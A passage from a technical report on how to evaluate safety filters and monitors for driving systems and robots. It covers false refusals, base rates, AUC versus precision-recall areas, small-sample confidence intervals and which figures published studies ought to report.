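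A track test for false activations can reveal a fault in the situations it includes, but it can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. If false activations occur independently, it takes about 3,000 hours of varied driving without one to show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one per 1,000 hours.

### A better driver can lower the filter's score

A measured unsafe accuracy may not last, because it depends on which unsafe actions the driving system proposes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in the CARLA simulator. The paper measured a monitor's coverage, which is the share of crashes it prevents among those the driving system would otherwise cause. Coverage resembles unsafe accuracy but also requires the braking to work.

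Coverage can fall while the monitor stays the same. Suppose a driving system creates 80 hazards that the monitor handles 90% of the time and 20 that it handles 20% of the time. The monitor prevents 72 + 4 = 76 crashes out of 100, so its coverage is 76%. Further training of the driving system removes 58 of the easier hazards and none of the harder ones. The monitor now prevents about 24 crashes out of 42, so its coverage is 57%.

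Crashes still fall in this example, from 24 to about 18. They would increase only if the new driving system created more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly.

Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of a learned driving system during its training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. A monitor used hand-written rules and lidar (a laser sensor) to estimate whether the car could still brake in time. They recorded each run without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before a crash.

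The table compares the second version with the fifth, in normal traffic and with twice as many vehicles:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

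With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes on its own, but 18% more when paired with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by an average of 39% across the four traffic levels.

These cars crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Because it can happen, engineers still need to retest a filter with each new version of the driving system.

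As the driving system improves, unsafe actions also become rarer, so the filter makes more needless interventions for each one it stops. In the heavier traffic, the monitor raised false alarms at 0.8% of time steps with the fifth version, or about 290 an hour at ten steps a second. A better driving system might even cause more false refusals if it learns bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that the monitor classifies as dangerous.

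### Frequent but small corrections

Oh and colleagues' racing study shows that people can tolerate frequent interventions if the corrections are small. They compared two filters that use the same learned safety value and differ only in when and how they intervene.

The conventional filter waits until the car is about to leave the set of safe states, then replaces the driver's input with a backup policy's. The human-centred filter starts earlier and limits how quickly safety may decrease. If the safest available action would keep the car at least 2 metres from any obstacle or track edge, the filter accepts any action that keeps the car at least 1.4 metres away. When it rejects an input, it tests 2,000 mixtures of the driver's input and the backup policy's, and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's input.

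Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with the conventional one and 25 with none. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in the assigned condition and five more minutes without help. They knew only that they might receive assistance in the middle session.

The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of driving time, compared with 19.7% for the conventional filter. But it changed the driver's input less on average, by 0.184 compared with 0.305 on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake.

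Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall, although the reduction in collisions was not significant. Neither safety measure differed significantly between the two filters.

Drivers with the human-centred filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the conventional filter, and their sense of control was not significantly weaker than that of unassisted drivers. They were also more satisfied than either other group. Among drivers with the conventional filter, the average sense of control fell between the first and second sessions.

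How much an intervention bothers drivers therefore depends heavily on how the filter carries it out. A filter that intervenes 50% more often can still bother them less. However, unassisted drivers reported the highest average sense of control, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest loss of that sense. Oh and colleagues also don't report how many interventions were unnecessary. Drivers near the limit of control on a racetrack also need help more often than drivers on a road.

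The last session gave weak evidence of another drawback. Once the help stopped, drivers from both filter groups became slightly slower than those who had never had it. The difference was not significant, but Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have relied on the filters instead of improving their own skills.

### Trials that would measure the cost ratio

A trial measuring both the crashes a filter prevents and those it causes would largely settle the disagreement. Researchers would run the same driving system through the same scenarios with and without the filter, letting it act from start to finish. Terrosi and colleagues' replay method could not reveal crashes caused by the monitor, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already coming. They call for simulations that include such crashes. The moving-ball maze trial did let its filters act throughout, but nothing in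 the maze could hit a stopped ball from behind.

The trial would need long stretches of ordinary driving, so that false refusals occur as often as they would on the road. Simulated drivers would have to follow closely and react late, as real ones do, instead of replaying recorded movements. Researchers should also record impact speeds, since a minor rear-end collision is less harmful than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph. A separate study with human drivers could measure how often they switch the filter off.

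If every miss leads to a crash and all crashes are equally severe, the cost ratio is the average number of false refusals it takes to cause one crash. In the earlier example, the vote of 30 filters prevents 0.29 crashes an hour and produces about 8,300 false refusals an hour. It makes the car safer only if fewer than one false refusal in 28,400 causes a crash. About ten hours of driving without a crash caused by a false refusal would show this with 95% confidence. For a driving system whose unsafe actions were a thousand times rarer, the same test would take about 10,000 hours.

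## Which published numbers reveal the gap

Until researchers run such trials, readers can judge a filter only by tests on recorded or simulated driving. Some common ways of reporting those tests hide the gap between a filter's accuracy on safe actions and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

### Overall accuracy can favour a monitor that catches nothing

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests monitors for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, as it drives in a simulator. This type of network turns camera images into a written explanation of its next manoeuvre and a planned trajectory. Each monitor checks a planned trajectory and either raises an alarm, the equivalent of a refusal, or does not. Human annotators labelled the 100 trajectories in the main test set, 9 as unsafe and 91 as safe.

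The study's own monitors use a language model to judge whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. The waypoint version gives the model only the trajectory's coordinates, and the lane-aware version adds its position relative to the lane. SelfOracle, an older method, raises an alarm when a network trained on normal camera images reproduces the current image badly. Time Headway raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. The overall accuracies below are calculated from the published counts.

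| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 | 88% |
| Time Headway | 4 | 33 | 62% |
| Waypoint, Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 68% |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 80% |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 actions, a monitor that does nothing has the highest overall accuracy. Among the real monitors, the most accurate overall caught no unsafe trajectories.

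Yu and colleagues mainly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of target cases caught). A monitor that never raises an alarm gets an F1 of zero, but F1 can stay nearly the same when false alarms fall sharply and missed cases rise. When the researchers required two alarms in a row from one lane-aware monitor, its precision at detecting inconsistent trajectories rose from 58% to 88% and its recall fell from 88% to 60%, while its F1 only changed from 0.70 to 0.71.

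### What a pair of accuracies and the AUC leave out

Safe and unsafe accuracy together show the gap at only one threshold, and changing the threshold can reverse it. The language models in this study score consistency from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or less triggers an alarm. If only a score of 1 triggered an alarm, the lane-aware monitors would catch 27 to 42% of inconsistent trajectories and pass at least 96% of consistent ones. If scores of 4 or less did, they would catch at least 88% and pass at most 62%.

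The AUC covers every threshold, including many that no driver would tolerate. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, July 2026) compares four monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving system in CARLA. The paper's own monitor, FusionMonitor, reads Apollo's internal signals, such as detected obstacles and planned paths. The other three are SelfOracle, a time-to-collision rule, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances. A frame counts as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. The thresholds were chosen to target false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against unsafe accuracy.

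| Scenario | Monitor | Unsafe accuracy, 5% false alarms | Unsafe accuracy, 1% false alarms | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Time to collision | 23.1 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 8.4 |
| Highway | RSS | 31.8 | 10.8 | 68.8 | 11.2 |
| Highway | SelfOracle | 30.6 | 8.3 | 78.2 | 12.5 |
| Highway | FusionMonitor | 47.0 | 17.6 | 87.2 | 20.8 |
| Intersection | Time to collision | 21.6 | 1.6 | 66.3 | 18.9 |
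| Intersection | RSS | 26.9 | 10.3 | 66.8 | 23.0 |
| Intersection | SelfOracle | 52.5 | 23.5 | 90.3 | 49.1 |
| Intersection | FusionMonitor | 76.3 | 54.3 | 96.5 | 74.9 |

On the highway, SelfOracle's AUC is nine points higher than RSS's, yet RSS catches slightly more unsafe frames at both false-alarm rates. SelfOracle's higher AUC comes from thresholds that produce more false alarms. Even a 5% rate means about one false alarm per second, since the simulation runs at roughly 20 frames per second. The part of the trade-off curve with false-alarm rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC, so even a large difference there barely changes it.

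One remedy is to measure only the useful part of the curve. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor of robot arms, taking the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40% and dividing it by 0.4. It counts a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the failure, and it defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful task attempts with any alarm. A filter that checks every frame would need a far lower cut-off.

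### The dispute over AUC and precision-recall curves

Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves can mislead readers about a classifier's reliability on such data because people misread a low false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that this rate divides false alarms by the number of negative cases, so many false alarms can still produce a low rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC for this reason in applications that must limit the share of detections that are false.

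The AUC compares pairs of one safe and one unsafe action, so the proportions of the two classes don't affect it. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues use simulations and a real case study to show that the trade-off curve is robust to class imbalance, and they consider the opposite view a misinterpretation. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare classes, is therefore wrong to warn that abundant normal examples may dominate the AUC.

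Precision does depend on the base rate. Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula, here with π for the base rate, U for unsafe accuracy and F for the false refusal rate:

precision = πU / (πU + (1 − π)F).

Unsafe frames make up 8.7% of the intersection test data and 2.7% of the highway data. At the 5% threshold, FusionMonitor's precision is 56% at the intersection and 20% on the highway. If the monitor were as accurate on highway frames, both safe and unsafe, as it is at the intersection, its highway precision would be about 27%. Most of the difference in precision therefore comes from the highway data's smaller share of unsafe frames.

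Comparing precision-recall areas can be misleading when unsafe frames are more common in one test set than in another. Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test containing only collision scenarios that FusionMonitor had failed to detect at the 1% threshold. On the highway, unsafe accuracy at the 5% threshold fell from 47.0% in the full test to 25.3% in the harder one, and the AUC fell from 87.2% to 85.4%. But the precision-recall area rose from 20.8% to 58.1%, because unsafe frames are much more common in a set made up entirely of collisions.

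The case for precision-recall curves is stronger when all the filters are tested on the same data. On the highway, the time-to-collision rule has a higher AUC than RSS but a lower precision-recall area. RSS catches more unsafe frames at both low false-alarm rates, so the precision-recall area gives the more useful ranking here. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of predicting missing connections in networks, also found that the two measures often disagree about which method is better when negatives outnumber positives ten to one, and it recommends the precision-recall area as the first choice.

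The measures differ because the precision-recall area gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Suppose the action scored riskiest is safe and the next is unsafe. Swapping them raises precision at the unsafe action from 1/2 to 1. Now suppose the fifth unsafe action is in 100th place, just below a safe one. Swapping those two raises precision at the unsafe action only from 5/100 to 5/99. The first swap improves the precision-recall area about a thousand times as much as the second, but both improve the AUC equally.

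That weighting suits an operator who can tolerate very few alarms. An operator who must catch nearly every hazard needs to know about the unsafe actions with the lowest scores, which have the least influence on the precision-recall area.

### False refusals at a fixed miss rate

An operator needs to know what share of safe actions the filter refuses at a chosen miss rate. This share doesn't depend on the base rate. The moving-ball study reported false refusals this way, and the full advantage of one latent over the others appeared only at the stricter miss limits.

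Yu and colleagues' results happen to allow one such comparison. They tested the lane-aware monitor with four different language models. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories with each, but raised 18, 21, 32 or 38 false alarms on the 91 safe ones, depending on the model. The worst version therefore interrupts safe driving about twice as often as the best, at the same observed miss rate.

Cheng and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate instead, so the rate required to catch nearly all unsafe frames has to be estimated. If FusionMonitor's scores follow normal curves that match its AUC, catching 95% of unsafe frames would mean flagging about 18% of safe frames at the intersection and 52% on the highway. Even with an AUC of 87.2% on the highway, the monitor could therefore interrupt about half of all safe driving there.

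A paper also needs to explain how its threshold was set. *VAE-Inf* flags the same share of cases as the rare class makes up in its dataset, such as the top 0.17% of credit card transactions when 0.17% are fraudulent. If that share matches the test data, misses and false alarms must be equal in number, even if one is more harmful than the other. Engineers setting a threshold for a filter used on the road also don't know the share of unsafe actions in advance.

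### What nine unsafe trajectories can show

With 9 unsafe cases, one decision changes unsafe accuracy by 11 points. A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. The simplest 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for small samples: if a monitor catches 0 of 9, it runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate being considered. For an observed share p in n cases and z = 1.96, it is

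(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Unsafe trajectories flagged | Observed unsafe accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 0% | 0 to 30% |
| 5 of 9 | 56% | 27 to 81% |
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 45 to 94% |

With Claude Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor caught seven unsafe trajectories and the waypoint monitor caught five. This difference could be due to chance. Even if the monitors disagreed on only two trajectories, both disagreements would favour the same monitor half the time by chance. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, each monitor caught seven. The evidence that lane information reduces false alarms is stronger, because it comes from 91 safe trajectories.

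A perfect score can also be weak evidence of a low miss rate. If a filter's true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives m ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, so after 100 hazards without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe trajectories that annotators had labelled inconsistent. The rule of three gives a somewhat high estimate for so small a sample, but the exact calculation still allows a miss rate of up to 35% on such cases.

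The safety labels need the same caution, because a second annotator checked only ten of the main pairs. The annotator agreed on safety for all ten, but that is still consistent with disagreement on up to a quarter of the others. Besides the 100 trajectories they used, Yu and colleagues left out 50 because annotators had judged the written reasoning unreliable, a check that no human would be there to make for a car on the road. Eight of those 50 were unsafe, so the published accuracies cover only 9 of the 17 unsafe trajectories.

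### Many frames, few accidents

The EvoEye test data appear much larger, but their unsafe frames come from a limited number of collisions:

| Scenario | Drives | Drives with a collision | Frames | Unsafe frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 25 (25%) | 55,147 | 1,475 (2.7%) |
| Intersection | 177 | 92 (52%) | 62,382 | 5,428 (8.7%) |

Each collision supplies about 59 unsafe frames, a twentieth of a second apart. If all 1,475 highway frames were independent, the confidence interval for FusionMonitor's unsafe accuracy of 47% would be 44 to 50%. It would widen to 29 to 66% if frames from the same collision always gave the same result, because there would be only 25 independent cases. The correct interval lies between these two. For m frames per collision with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent cases is the number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the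 1,475 frames are equivalent to about 49 independent cases.

Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole drives:

1. Draw as many drives as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Keep every frame of each drawn drive and recalculate both accuracies.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

If the filter missed nothing in the original data, every resample also has zero misses. The rule of three then gives a better limit, where n is the number of independent accidents.

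Cheng and colleagues report the spread over three training runs, a separate source of uncertainty, as 8.3 points for FusionMonitor on the highway. They also retrained the monitor on simulated scenarios chosen to target its errors, which raised unsafe accuracy at the 5% threshold from 47.0% to 53.9% on the highway and from 76.3% to 77.6% at the intersection. The highway gain is smaller than that spread and could be chance, although the AUC also rose, from 87.2% to 90.0%.

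Scoring whole drives instead of individual frames can reverse the ranking of two monitors. FusionMonitor catches more frames than SelfOracle, but if a single alarm in the three seconds before impact counts as a detection, SelfOracle catches 97.3% of highway collisions at the 5% threshold and FusionMonitor 81.3%. Random alarms on 5% of frames would catch about 95% of collisions under this rule, because an alarm on any of 59 frames counts. If detection requires ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle catches 12.0% and FusionMonitor 34.7%.

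The text of the EvoEye paper doesn't report how many safe drives contain a false alarm. A 5% false alarm rate per frame could affect 5% of safe drives if the alarms cluster in a few drives, or nearly all of them if the alarms are spread out. Without the number of safe drives affected, readers can't tell from the detection rates for whole drives which monitor is more useful.

The labelling rule also affects the results. In one highway example, the retrained monitor starts warning roughly four seconds before the collision. The three-second rule counts the start of this useful warning as a false alarm. Yang and Sibai label only the last half-second before impact as unsafe, so most of the warning would count as a false alarm under their rule.

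### When "false-positive rate" means misses

In EvoEye, the false-positive rate is the share of safe frames that the monitor flags, which this report calls the false refusal rate. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the share of unsafe steps that the network classifies as feasible, which this report calls the miss rate.

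Their method, FOCAL, learns a policy from recorded data. At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions, and a network called the hazard critic rejects those it expects to lead to a violation. If any actions remain, FOCAL takes the one with the highest expected reward. The table converts the published error rates for three simulated robot tasks:

| Task | "False-positive rate" | "False-negative rate" | Unsafe accuracy | Safe accuracy |
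|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 74.3% | 67.6% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 87.5% | 78.1% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 77.9% | 68.8% |

The critic is more accurate on unsafe steps in all three tasks. A reader who assumed EvoEye's definition would swap the last two columns and conclude that the critic is more accurate on safe steps.

On two other tasks, no violations occurred, so Keswani and colleagues correctly leave the miss rate undefined instead of reporting zero. Their table also gives a precision of 100% for these tasks, but any critic would get 100% on them, because precision is the share of "feasible" judgements that no violation followed.

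The labels mark a step as unsafe if a violation occurs at that step or later in the episode. A harmless action can therefore count as unsafe because of a mistake a hundred steps later. The rates also cover only the actions FOCAL selected after the critic had filtered the candidates, so they may not apply to another policy's proposals.

The paper reports rewards and safety costs for nine driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, but not the critic's accuracy on safe actions or on unsafe ones. FOCAL's average safety cost was 70% of the permitted limit. That is useful evidence about the whole system, but it can't show whether the cost was below the limit because the critic recognises danger or because the policy seldom proposes dangerous actions.

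### What to report

Yang and Sibai report both accuracies, the AUC, the spread over five seeds, their labelling rule and their data split. They omit the number of unsafe actions, the trade-off curves, false refusals at fixed miss rates and any test of a filter in control of a car. A fuller report would contain the following:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number of safe and unsafe actions, and of separate drives and accidents | In EvoEye's highway test, 1,475 unsafe frames come from only 25 collisions. |
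| Base rate in the test data and, if known, on the road | Precision changes with the base rate even if the filter doesn't. |
| Labelling rule and a definition of each error | The same frame can be safe under one rule and unsafe under another, and "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. |
| Safe and unsafe accuracy, with intervals from resampled drives | Overall accuracy can hide a filter that catches nothing, and intervals based on frames are too narrow. |
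| The whole trade-off curve | It shows whether a different threshold would close the gap. |
| False refusals at stated miss rates, such as 5% and 1% | Operators need to know what a given level of protection costs in interrupted driving. |
| How the threshold was chosen, and on which data | A threshold tuned on the test data makes the filter look better than it is. |
| Data split, with whole drives kept together | SafeLink's zero misses came from its own training positions. Podolinsky and colleagues' early-detection score fell from 67.8% on familiar tasks to 39.0% on new skills. |
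| Spread over training seeds | The same method can produce a filter that accepts almost everything or one that refuses almost everything. |
| Collisions, interruptions and completed routes with and without the filter in control | Tests on recorded actions can't reveal crashes that the filter itself causes. |
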